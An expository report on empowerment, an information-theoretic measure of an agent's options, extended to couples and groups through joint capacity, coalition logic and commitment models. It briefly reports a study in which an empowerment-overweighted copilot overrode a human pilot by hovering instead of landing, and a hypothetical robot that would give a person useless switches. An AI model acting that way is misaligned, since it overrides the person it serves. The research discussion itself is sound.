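# Measuring What Couples, Families and Communities Can Do Together: Joint Empowerment and Individual Option Counts

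## What empowerment measures, and why commitment lowers the score

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect its own future. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry, and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to score situations. A robot in the middle of an open room scores higher than the same robot wedged into a corner, and a traveller with a passport scores higher than one without. The score doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so a machine can compute it without knowing anyone's goals.

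That indifference causes trouble when the agent is a person. People marry, have children and stay in the town where they grew up, and each of these tends to shrink the range of futures that their own actions can bring about. By this measure, they have made themselves worse off. One attractive reply, though less simple than it sounds, is that perhaps we should measure the couple, the family or the village instead. A wife may have fewer options than she had when single, but the couple may be able to do things that neither partner could do alone.

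### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined the quantity as the "information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel". A channel, in communications engineering, is anything that takes a symbol in at one end and yields something readable at the other, and its capacity is the most information it can carry per use. For empowerment, the sender is the agent now, the symbols are the actions open to it, and the message arrives as the state of the world some steps later. In symbols:

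E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The first entropy measures how varied the possible later states are, and the second measures how varied they remain once we know what the agent did. The difference between them is the mutual information I, the variety that the agent's actions account for. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. These probabilities are used only for the calculation, and nobody has to act according to them.

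In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to counting outcomes. The action determines the result, so the second entropy is zero, and the first is largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly over the outcomes it can reach. Eight reachable outcomes give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one thing among eight. If we call the number of distinct outcomes a person can bring about her option count, then empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that count. Two actions with the same result count once. Randomness can reduce empowerment to zero. Suppose a person can pull either of two levers, and each turns a lamp red or green on the toss of a fair coin. There are two possible outcomes, but she has zero bits of empowerment because her choice of lever has no effect on the colour.

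Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment: An Introduction*, observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to keep one's options open. They add that an agent's influence counts only if the agent can perceive it, and that having no perceptible influence on anything is zero empowerment, which the measure treats as equivalent to death. They want the measure to apply to any agent, and to treat money in a bank account, status in a troop of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium alike.

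Whoever computes the score still has to decide how many steps ahead to look and which features of the world count as part of the outcome, and neither decision is neutral when the subject is a marriage.

### Assistants that do not know the goal

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose drive for artificial agents, so that designers would not have to tune a separate utility function for every case. The measure became relevant to marriages and children later, when researchers built assistants designed to raise the empowerment of the person they serve rather than their own.

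An assistant is usually designed to infer a person's goal from her actions and then help her reach it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can fail. In its simulation, a person stands in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for her to move, and the assistant doesn't know which square she wants to reach. An assistant that inferred her goal from a short list that included it got her there every time, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the list left out her goal, and to 50% when it contained every square on the grid. The assistant would put a block on the square she wanted, and she would stand next to it and wait. An assistant that instead maximised the number of distinct positions that she and the blocks could end up in succeeded in every trial, but took 4.8 steps. Inference is therefore better when the assistant has a short list that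 includes her goal, and maximising the number of reachable positions is safer when it doesn't.

The same researchers then had 20 people steer a simulated lunar lander with a software copilot. With an empowerment term in the copilot's training, successful landings rose from 17% to 33%. (Strictly, the term was a cheap stand-in for empowerment, the spread of final positions over ten random continuations.)

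More recently, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger problems in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, training assistants for simulated cooks in a video-game kitchen. They also proved that, under certain assumptions and over long enough horizons, their version of empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward a person can expect. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly across all states of the world, so the guarantee applies to the average over those goals and offers little to someone with one particular goal.

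*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a language model that suggests code. The assistant learns to fill in code that any programmer would have written the same way and to stop where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving the decisions to the human. Of 18 programmers who compared it with a standard assistant, 78% said they would rather use it. The study was small and used contest-style problems, but it involved real people, and it gives some sense of why an assistant that writes the boilerplate and then stops is appealing.

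### Effective empowerment

The maximum in the definition is hard to compute, and much of this work does not compute it. Myers and colleagues instead use "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's current action and later states when the person and the assistant behave as they actually do. They sum this over time, giving later moments less weight. Ellis and colleagues use a rough estimate of an upper bound on effective empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, describes empowerment as mutual information, without the maximum.

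The two quantities can differ greatly. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, consider an agent with a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine do the same thing and one does something else. The capacity is one bit, because the agent has two distinct options. If all hundred actions are equally likely, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The information generated by actual behaviour can never exceed the capacity because, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, capacity is the maximum over all mixtures of actions, and actual behaviour is one of those mixtures.

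Capacity falls when something closes an option, but effective empowerment, the mutual information under a person's actual behaviour, also falls when he commits to one option. Suppose a man has eight places he could go after work, and he goes home nine evenings in ten and spreads the tenth evenly over the other seven. His empowerment, measured as capacity, is 3 bits, but his effective empowerment is about 0.75 bits. If he went home every night, his effective empowerment would be zero, even though he could still go to any of the other seven places.

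### One person's numbers

Suppose a woman could live in any of four towns and take either of two jobs in each. If her choices fully determine the outcome, and we describe her life only by her town and job, she can reach 8 outcomes and her empowerment is 3 bits.

Now she promises her sister that they will run the family bakery together. If the promise binds her, she loses one of the two jobs, which leaves 4 outcomes and 2 bits. If instead she has a child she can raise in only two of the four towns, that also leaves 4 outcomes and 2 bits. If she cannot bring herself to leave her home town, she has 2 outcomes and 1 bit. If all three are true, her only outcome is to run the bakery and raise the child in her home town, and her score is zero, which Salge and colleagues equate with death.

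Going from 8 outcomes to 4 lowers her empowerment by one bit, whether the lost half consisted of lives she would never have chosen or contained the life she most wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a person has one of four possible goals and three moves in which to pursue it. A robot can either clear the way, so that she can attain any of the four, or block all of them and give her a board of seven switches that control nothing she cares about. At each move she may flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and a score of 9 bits. Clearing the way scores about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches.

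Including goals in the measure answers the complaint about switches, but commitment still lowers the baker's score. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise channel capacity for leaving out goals and replace it with a score based on a person's chances of attaining each of many possible goals. Under their formula, someone who can choose among k goals and is sure of attaining whichever she picks has log₂ k bits. If the baker goes from eight such goals to four, she again loses exactly one bit, because the formula gives no extra weight to the goals she actually holds.

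The arithmetic depends on how we define commitment and which outcomes we count. A commitment here means an undertaking that removes some of a person's later actions or attaches a penalty to them, and a penalty alone does not lower empowerment. If the baker can break her promise and face only a quarrel, she can still take the other job, so her empowerment is unchanged unless the quarrel itself rules something out. The choice of outcomes matters too. If the description of the world is detailed enough to include a parent teaching a daughter the violin, which a childless person cannot do, having a child may add more outcomes than it removes. Commitment therefore only tends to lower the score, and this holds best when the description is limited to things that commitments restrict, such as where people live, what they do for a living and whether they can leave.

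### People who want to be bound

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, "yet we do not want assistive agents to stymie families from having children." More generally, pursuing one goal often means giving up the capacity to pursue others. People do this knowingly, and they accept or even welcome being tied down by what they want.

Du and colleagues' lunar lander experiment offers some evidence that commitment lowers empowerment. When they gave the empowerment term too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot, who wanted to land, and concentrated on hovering. Hovering keeps empowerment higher because a lander in the air can still come down in many places, and landing uses up those options.

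Turning down the weight on empowerment worked in the lander game because a separate reward for landing offset the empowerment term. An assistant that does not know what a person wants has no comparable reward to use. The title of Klyubin and colleagues' companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), includes a condition that commitments do not meet, since someone who marries does not think that all else is equal.

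### Measuring the group instead

The other response is to keep the measure but apply it to the couple, family or community as a unit. A commitment that lowers each member's empowerment by one bit may raise the unit's by several.

Empowerment researchers have come close to this but have not quite taken it up. Myers and colleagues assume a single human and say that practitioners must think about whom to empower. Heitzig and Potham take it as an axiom that a population's power depends only on the power of each individual in it, but note in a footnote that one could instead define a group's collective power by its capability to attain collective goals. Measuring several agents together also requires new mathematical decisions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents,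 because the channel then has several senders.

The proposal contains two easily confused claims. The first is that the group is the right unit, which is a claim about what matters that no simulation could settle. The second is that commitment raises the group's score. This is a claim about fact and arithmetic, and it is true only if the commitment opens more joint outcomes than it closes.

Either could be true without the other. The holiday example already treats the family as the unit, and its options still go down, because the child shrinks the list of destinations for everyone at once. Conversely, one might grant that marriage lets two people do much more together and still hold that only each individual's condition matters in the end, a view called ethical individualism. On that view, the couple's extra power is good only so far as it benefits the husband and the wife.

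The second claim has some support in a related case. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot maximising their goal-based measure should generally commit publicly to a course of action. The robot gives up options, but a person who knows what it will do can plan around it and attain more of her possible goals. On their account, a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to commit, because that measure leaves out what the person believes. So whether commitment is worthwhile may depend on the measure chosen, even before groups are considered.

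The proposal is difficult to carry out for three reasons. First, members' power has to be combined into one figure, and a rule that adds up their separate scores can rank a marriage differently from a rule that treats the couple as a single agent. Second, someone has to decide who counts as a member, and a family's score may depend on whether it includes the child, the grandmother or the partner who has moved out. Third, a commitment may let the group do more because nobody can easily leave, in which case the group's gain weakens each member's exit option, the ability to leave whatever the consequences.

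## Mathematical definitions of what several people can do together

One person's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from her actions to the later state of the world. When two people act in the same world, the channel has two senders, and its capacity is no longer a single number. At least four quantities could reasonably serve as a couple's score. They agree when neither partner's actions interfere with the other's, but can otherwise differ greatly.

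### Four measures and two houses

Suppose a couple live in a house with two lamps, and each partner controls the switch for one of them. The house next door has one lamp on the stairs, with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. In both houses, each partner decides once whether to flip their switch.

Summed empowerment adds up the members' individual scores. Each person's score depends on what the other does, so we have to make an assumption about that. The simplest is that the other person's action is fixed and known. In the two-lamp house each partner then has 1 bit. The sum is 2 bits, which is right, since the house can end up in four states. On the stairs each partner also has 1 bit, because each can turn the lamp on or off if the other switch is left alone. The sum is again 2 bits because it counts the same lamp twice,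 but this house has only two possible states.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) mentions but doesn't adopt a weighted sum of a bystander's empowerment and that of the person an assistant serves. Some papers call a sum of individual empowerments "joint empowerment", which makes it easy to mistake for joint capacity.

Uncoordinated capacity and joint capacity both treat the couple's actions as one message. Write A and B for the two partners' actions and S′ for the state that results. Then:

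Uncoordinated capacity = max I(A, B; S′) over all p(a)p(b)

Joint capacity = max I(A, B; S′) over all p(a, b)

Both definitions maximize the same formula, but over different ways of choosing. Uncoordinated capacity requires the partners to choose independently, while joint capacity allows them to link their choices in any way, as if one person controlled both. Both capacities are 2 bits in the two-lamp house and 1 bit on the stairs.

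The remaining measure gives each member a separate score and treats everyone else's actions as noise. It comes from *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which borrows a model that engineers call an interference channel. Each agent sends to a receiver of its own, namely its own future state, and the other agents' actions leak into that receiver. When an agent has just one thing to control, and both its actions and the disturbances follow bell curves, its score in bits is

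½ log₂ (1 + signal / (noise + interference))

With a signal of strength 3, background noise of 1 and no interference, that is 1 bit. If a partner's actions add interference of strength 2, it falls to half a bit. Each agent has a limited budget of effort and spreads it over the things it can control, with more going where its actions have the clearest effect. The agents re-solve this problem in turn until none can raise its own score by changing alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. (Simulated agents that act on this score sometimes cooperate and sometimes dominate one another.)

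In this calculation, your partner's present choices can only lower your score, though their earlier acts may have left you in a better position. In the staircase example, if your partner tosses a coin to decide whether to flip the switch, your own flip doesn't change the chance of light, so you have zero bits. The couple therefore has 2 bits, 1 bit or none from the same lamp, depending on the measure.

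### Two senders and one receiver

The distinction between uncoordinated and joint capacity comes from *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012). They call uncoordinated capacity "total capacity". They modelled two agents in one environment as a multiple-access channel, in which several transmitters send to a single receiver. Here the receiver is the next state of the world, and the effects of both agents' actions all have to pass through it. Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), had already reported that coordination raises empowerment for one class of such channels.

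A total for the couple doesn't tell us how the partners share it. For that there is the capacity region, the set of all pairs of rates (r_A, r_B), in bits, at which the two can send at once:

r_A ≤ I(A; S′ | B)

r_B ≤ I(B; S′ | A)

r_A + r_B ≤ I(A, B; S′)

The first line limits one partner to what her action adds once we know his, and the second does the same for him. The third limits their total. The region for the two-lamp house is a square, because each partner can have a full bit whatever the other does. The region for the stairs is a triangle, because the partners share a single bit, which either can have whole or they can split.

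Joint capacity is never below uncoordinated capacity, because two people who can coordinate can also choose independently. The maximum for joint capacity therefore covers every arrangement available to the uncoordinated couple, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller.

Partners' joint capacity can be larger when they coordinate. Suppose they vote yes or no on whether to move house, and a coin settles any tie. (Capdepuy and colleagues study this case as the totalistic channel.) If each votes independently, their votes can convey at most half a bit about the result, because the coin decides half the time. If they agree to vote alike, there are no ties, and their capacity doubles to a full bit.

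### Who wrote the plan?

To coordinate, two people need information they both have, such as a note on the fridge. Capdepuy and colleagues call this common information C and ask how much the couple's actions convey to someone who has already read the note. They prove that this amount never exceeds the uncoordinated capacity, so measured this way, the whole gain from coordination disappears.

Any link between the partners' actions comes from the note, so once we fix its contents, the partners choose independently. For each possible note, their actions therefore convey at most the uncoordinated capacity, so the average over all notes can't exceed that capacity either.

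The missing bits are in the note. Because it affects the world only through what the partners do,

I(A, B; S′) = I(C; S′) + I(A, B; S′ | C)

The last term is the information the actions convey to someone who has read the note, and it cannot exceed the uncoordinated capacity. Any information beyond that capacity must come from I(C; S′), the information the note carries about the outcome.

Who wrote the note matters for the proposal to measure the couple. If the two of them wrote it over breakfast, they chose the plan, and it makes sense to credit them with that choice. If his mother wrote it, the extra bits belong to her. If he writes all the notes and she does what they say, the joint capacity is exactly what it would be if they made every decision together, so it measures how much the couple could do together but not which of them would be deciding.

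### How much can coordination add?

Capdepuy and colleagues used brute force to look for a limit on how much coordination can increase capacity. They computed the uncoordinated and joint capacities of every channel in which each agent has two actions, the world has four outcomes, and all probabilities are multiples of a quarter. There are 35 ways to distribute such probabilities over four outcomes, and four pairs of actions, so there are 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels. Coordination at most doubled the capacity, and they found no exception in searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes. They presented this limit as a suggestion based on numerical results and didn't claim a proof.

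They also compared the gain with the amount of coordination, measured as the mutual information between the two agents' actions. In most of the channels, the gain in bits was no larger than the coordination, as one would expect. It was larger in a few, including a well-known channel in which two people each choose 0 or 1 and the output is only the sum. Independent choices give 1.5 bits and coordinated ones give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, so about 0.082 bits of coordination produce a gain of about 0.085 bits. They could not explain this and guessed that the shared information somehow gets used twice.

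A later result suggests that this small discrepancy isn't a fluke. In *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016) gave the senders a helper, connected to each of them by limited-capacity links. For a class of channels that includes this one, they prove that the gain per bit of help grows without limit as the amount of help approaches zero, although the total gain shrinks too. On this account, two people who barely talk may gain a surprising amount from the little they say.

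To see how coordination works in space, Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents on a line of tiles, where they can't share a tile. Both move at once, for one step. If one tries to enter a tile that the other is not vacating, nobody moves, and if both head for the same empty tile, a coin decides who gets it. When the agents could only go left or right, coordination added nothing. When they could also stay put, the results depended on how far apart they started:

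| Starting position | Uncoordinated capacity (bits) | Joint capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |

We can recover the joint figures by counting distinct results. With two tiles between the agents, there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of moves, each giving a distinct result, so the joint figure is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. With one tile between them, the only conflict occurs when both step into the gap. They need to agree to avoid this, and the eight remaining pairs give log₂ 8 = 3. When the agents are side by side, four of the nine pairs leave both where they were, so there are six distinct results.

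In this table, coordination gains the agents at most about 0.08 bits. They gain far more from standing two tiles apart, where they can't get in each other's way. But two agents on this line can't build or lift anything together, so they can help each other only by keeping clear. Any strong case for measuring the couple must come from worlds where some things happen only when two people act together.

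### A matching example

The following example is original to this report. Two people each pick one of n plans for the coming year, where n is at least 2. If they pick the same plan, it happens. Otherwise, nothing happens.

Together they can bring about any of the n plans, or none of them by deliberately choosing different ones. These n + 1 outcomes give them a joint capacity of log₂(n + 1) bits, which grows without limit as n increases. Their uncoordinated capacity is at most 3/(e ln 2), or about 1.59 bits, for every n.

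To prove this, let p_i be the probability that the first person picks plan i, and q_i the probability that the second does. They choose independently, so plan i happens with probability p_i q_i. Let z be the probability that nothing happens. The choices fully settle the outcome, so the information they convey is just the entropy of the outcome:

H = −Σ p_i q_i log₂(p_i q_i) − z log₂ z

Now write h(x) for −x log₂ x. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which lets us split the first term in two:

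H = Σ q_i h(p_i) + Σ p_i h(q_i) + h(z)

The function h is largest at x = 1/e, where it equals 1/(e ln 2), about 0.531. The probabilities q_i add up to 1, so the first sum is a weighted average of numbers that are at most 0.531, and is therefore at most 0.531. The same argument applies to the second sum, and h(z) is also at most 0.531. Three times this bound is about 1.59, which completes the proof.

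With nine plans the joint capacity is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, more than twice the ceiling of 1.59. So from n = 9 onwards, coordination is certain to more than double what the pair can do, and the ratio keeps growing. (A tighter argument, using the concavity of h, lowers the ceiling to about 1.51 bits and shows that n = 8 already passes double.) The limit that Capdepuy and colleagues saw in their small channels therefore doesn't hold in general. Their puzzling case, in which only the sum can be observed, is this example with n = 2, where the gain is tiny.

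The table gives all four measures in bits. For the "noise" row, each person's partner chooses uniformly at random. In the matching worlds, this leaves a person with (log₂ n)/n bits, because her choice takes effect one time in n and otherwise nothing happens.

| Measure | Two lamps | Stairs lamp | Matching, 2 plans | Matching, 9 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed empowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each member, with the other as noise | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
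| Uncoordinated capacity | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Joint capacity | 2 | 1 | 1.58 | 3.32 |

Summed empowerment is 2 bits in all four worlds. In the matching worlds, this is because we hold the partner's pick fixed, which leaves each person two options, going along with it or not. The sum overstates what the couple can do on the stairs and understates it when they have nine plans to match on. As the list of plans grows, the noise score falls toward zero while joint capacity keeps rising.

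We designed this world so that nobody can do anything alone. The proportional gain from coordination would be smaller if each person also had projects of her own. The example doesn't involve commitment either, since two people who want to pick the same plan only need to talk to each other. Joint capacity also ignores the effort of reaching agreement. In the nine-plan case, a pair who spread their deliberate mismatches evenly need about 2.4 bits of coordination to reach full joint capacity, and they gain about 1.8 bits.

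Joint capacity depends on what two people could do if they coordinated freely, so two strangers have the same joint capacity as a husband and wife with the same available actions. If we score both pairs by joint capacity, we ignore the coordination that marriage makes possible. We could instead score the strangers by their uncoordinated capacity and the spouses by their joint capacity, but that assumes marriage supplies perfect coordination. Marriage presumably gives most couples some coordination, though not perfect coordination, and none of the four measures shows how much.

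### Influence that serves no goal

None of the four measures accounts for what people want. In the matching example, the couple would have 3.32 bits whether the nine plans were nine careers or nine ways of arranging a spice rack.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give general formulas for their example of the robot and the useless switches. A board of m switches over T moves is worth T log₂(m + 1) bits. A clear path to N goals is worth log₂(NT + 1) bits, because the only things that can vary are whether the human reaches a goal, which one she reaches first, and when. The value of the switches grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the value of the path grows only with its logarithm, so with enough moves the useless board can be worth more than the path by any margin. The example has only one human, but two could share the board.

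Goal-attainment power, the replacement that Heitzig and Potham propose, starts from a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal g they ask how likely she would be to attain it if she pursued it, given how other people can be expected to behave, with some discount for delay. That gives a number C_g between 0 and 1. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

where ζ (zeta) is a fixed number greater than 1. They derive this form from axioms. Power in two unconnected areas of life should add up, which is why there is a logarithm. Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining should change nothing. And reliable control should count for more than unreliable control, which forces ζ above 1. They suggest that ζ = 2 is a natural choice.

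A larger ζ gives less weight to goals that a person is not certain to attain. For example, if one woman is certain to attain either of two goals, whichever she picks, and another has an even chance at any of four, then with ζ = 1 the sum is 2 for both, and each has 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first woman still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. For the same reason, this measure gives low values to people who depend on others they can't coordinate with. In the matching world with nine plans and a partner who picks at random, each plan has C = 1/9, so with ζ = 2 the nine plans together add only 1/9 to the sum. If the partner could be relied on to go along, they would add 9.

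Unlike capacity, the measure also allows for human error. Heitzig and Potham prove that giving an error-prone person more options increases her power only up to a point, after which more options reduce it because she becomes too likely to choose wrongly. A ninetieth plan may therefore reduce a fallible couple's power, whereas every added plan increases their joint capacity.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that a couple could have goal-attainment power of its own and that a whole population's score could then depend on the power of every group within it, but they don't develop the idea. Presumably the couple's chance of attaining each collective goal would go into the same formula. This would require a list of goals for the couple and a model of how the two behave when they pursue one together, and it isn't obvious where either would come from. The number of groups is also a difficulty,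 because it grows from three for two people, counting each person alone, to more than 10³⁰ for a village of a hundred.

Since every goal on the list has equal weight, a couple who can attain forty things neither wants will score higher than a couple who can attain the three things both want. Goal-attainment power excludes the useless switches only if whoever writes the list leaves them off.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate goal-attainment power to capacity through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the information that events carry about which goal the person was pursuing. If no two goals can be satisfied at once and none is satisfied at the start, high goal-attainment power guarantees high revelation, and high revelation guarantees high capacity. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. The switches show that capacity can be high when revelation is zero.

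Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose a husband reliably misunderstands his wife, so that they end up in the mountains when she tries to arrange a week by the sea, and vice versa. An observer who knows this can tell from the destination exactly what she wanted. In the paper's numerical version, a person with two possible goals gets what she pursues 90% of the time, and revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two results are swapped, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants.

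Those are contrived cases, so they also tried 50,000 randomly generated situations in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was scrambled. Capacity and revelation mostly rose and fell together, but the situation with the highest capacity out of 50 was also the one with the highest revelation only 57.8% of the time. Capacity is therefore only a rough guide to whether people can get what they might want, even in situations that weren't designed to make it fail.

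### What a group can force

Another tradition studies what a group can guarantee, without using probabilities. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took the idea from social choice theory, which can be used to study, for example, which election results a bloc of voters can force. The main tool is the effectivity function, which *Beyond Ability* (2026) defines as assigning to each coalition, meaning any set of people, the family of outcome sets that it can enforce. In coalition logic, the formal language that Pauly built on this, ⟨C⟩φ means that the members of coalition C have some combination of actions that makes φ true whatever everyone outside C does.

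*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) uses a two-person example that amounts to a single joint project. Each person has two actions, and the project succeeds only if both choose the first. Neither can ensure success alone, because the other may not cooperate, but together they can. In the matching world, a person who picks plan 3 guarantees that the outcome will be either plan 3 or nothing. So on her own she can veto any plan by picking another, but she can't force one. Together, the two can force any plan.

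The central principle is superadditivity. If one coalition can ensure φ, and another with no members in common can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both. This holds because each coalition can act as it would have alone, and its actions guarantee its outcome whatever outsiders do, including the other coalition. By similar reasoning, a larger coalition can ensure everything that a smaller one inside it can. Wang points out that inability doesn't combine in this way. Two people may each be unable to bring something about alone but able to do it together, as in the joint project.

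Guarantees are more demanding than capacities, and for families they can be too demanding. A household that relies on a friendly neighbour to mind the children can't guarantee childcare, since she might refuse, so its effectivity is the same as if she were an enemy. Goal-attainment power would take into account that she nearly always says yes. Effectivity functions also yield no single score. They list what each group can enforce, and unless one group's list contains another's, the lists alone don't show which group has more power.

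Superadditivity implies that people never lose power by joining forces, provided that the situation stays the same and everyone keeps all the actions they had before. The inequality between joint and uncoordinated capacity rests on the same condition. Commitments take actions away, so neither result can be used to defend them. Suppose one partner in the matching world promises her employer something that rules out plan 3. Plan 3 needs both partners, so the other partner loses it too, and the couple's joint capacity falls from log₂(n + 1) to log₂ n.

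## When commitment reverses the ranking: worked models

Suppose two unattached people each have 8 ways to spend the next few years, and neither's choice limits the other's. Together they can bring about 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, so their joint capacity, the score of the pair treated as one sender, is 6 bits. Marrying leaves each of them 4 of the 8, which makes 16 combinations, or 4 bits. In exchange, they can take up any one of J joint projects, such as running a farm, which neither could manage alone. (The example and its numbers are original to this reference.) There is an argument that no number of projects would make up for the 48 lost combinations, although the obvious answer is more than 48.

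### The no-gain argument

Joint capacity treats the pair as a single controller who picks both people's actions, and takes the maximum over the controller's ways of choosing. A commitment that only removes actions leaves fewer ways of choosing, so it can't raise joint capacity. The same reasoning showed that joint capacity is at least as high as uncoordinated capacity.

If the married couple can run a farm, a controller directing both people could also have made them run it before the wedding. The unattached pair then has 64 + J outcomes and the married pair has 16 + J, so the married pair has 48 fewer outcomes regardless of the value of J.

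Changing the measure makes little difference. If each partner gives up some actions, every way of choosing independently from the shorter lists was already available with the longer ones, so uncoordinated capacity can't rise either. Goal-attainment power, the score built from the chances of reaching each of many possible goals, can't rise as long as the controller makes no mistakes, because removing plans can't improve the best chance of reaching any goal.

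Mistakes make a difference, because too many options reduce an error-prone person's power. If she is e^β times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other, Heitzig and Potham estimate that her best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where ζ sets how heavily unreliable goals are penalized. With ζ = 2 and a couple nine times as likely to pick the right item as any given wrong one, the best size is 8. With 64 combinations, this couple gets what it wants one time in eight, and 64 × (1/8)² = 1, which is 0 bits of power. With 16, it succeeds three times in eight, and 16 × (3/8)² = 2.25, or about 1.17 bits. So a couple that makes enough mistakes gains power from marrying even if it has no joint projects, because marrying removes 48 combinations. Removing any other 48 would help just as much. The model also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the whole menu, but people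 presumably never consider most of it.

The more important weakness in the no-gain argument is that it assumes a single controller. In the stairs lamp example, she has zero bits of empowerment while he flips his switch at random, and one bit once he promises to leave it alone. His promise only removed an action, but her empowerment still rose because she had never controlled his switch.

### Where a gain can come from

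That promise gave her assurance about what he would do. Assurance is one of three sources of gain, along with a shared plan and new powers.

A shared plan lifts a pair from uncoordinated capacity towards joint capacity. In the matching world with nine plans, the gain was about 1.8 bits. But two people can agree on a plan by talking, without marrying. A conversation can't give either of them assurance that the other will still be following the plan in three years.

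A commitment that creates new powers adds pairs of actions to M as well as removing some. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that can't be sued can't make a convincing promise to repay a loan, so it can't borrow. Similarly, two people who make themselves jointly liable for a debt may be able to borrow what neither could borrow alone. Two people who pool their savings may be able to buy the farm, though neither can then spend the money without the other. How much a legal status adds depends on the law and the lender, so we can't work it out by arithmetic.

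### Forty-nine projects

Suppose for now that all J projects come from new powers, so unattached people can't do them at all. The married pair then has 16 + J outcomes, compared with 64 for the unattached pair, so the ranking reverses only if J exceeds 48. With 49 projects the couple has 65 outcomes, or 6.02 bits, which is only 0.02 more than the unattached pair. To lead by one bit, the couple would need 112 projects.

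The couple should be compared with the same two people unattached, because a comparison with one single person overstates what marriage adds. A single person has 8 options, or 3 bits, and the couple has 16 combinations, or 4 bits, so marriage seems to add a bit even when there are no joint projects (J = 0). But in that case the couple can do nothing together that they couldn't do apart, and each partner has lost half of their options. The extra bit comes from counting two people against one. Even if marriage left each partner only 3 of the 8 options, the couple would have 9 combinations and would still appear to be ahead.

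Few joint projects are strictly closed to unmarried people. Two friends can buy a farm together, but the risk that either might walk away usually stops them.

### Binding oneself

Discussions of how giving up options can be a source of strength usually start with Schelling, who wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. The seller, who knows about the bet, can now sell at $16,000 or not at all.

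This doesn't carry straight over to marriage, because in the sale the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. Schelling deliberately chose such cases and set aside bargaining that makes both sides better off. A husband who used the tactic on his wife might get his way more often, but the couple could do no more than before. If both used it, they could do less. Schelling warns that two people who commit themselves at the same time may get locked into incompatible positions. For example, a wife might promise her employer to stay in one town while her husband promises his to move to another.

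Schelling's discussion of promises is closer to what we need. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and Schelling holds that one is needed whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly promise never to inform on him. The release may not happen, because the prisoner cannot make that promise binding. If someone could take away his option of going to the police, he would go free. Removing one person's action thus opens an outcome that both people want, which is what the defence of marriage requires.

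Schelling also shows how people can build trust without binding themselves. Suppose two parties would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither dares to go first. They can take turns giving small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. Couples who live together before they buy a house are doing something like this. To the extent that this assures them without marriage, we shouldn't count that assurance as a benefit of marriage.

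### How much assurance is enough?

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) puts numbers on a story from Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between hunting hare and hunting stag. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. If p is the probability that the other hunter joins the stag hunt, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is as likely as not to join should hunt hare, even though both would be better off with the stag.

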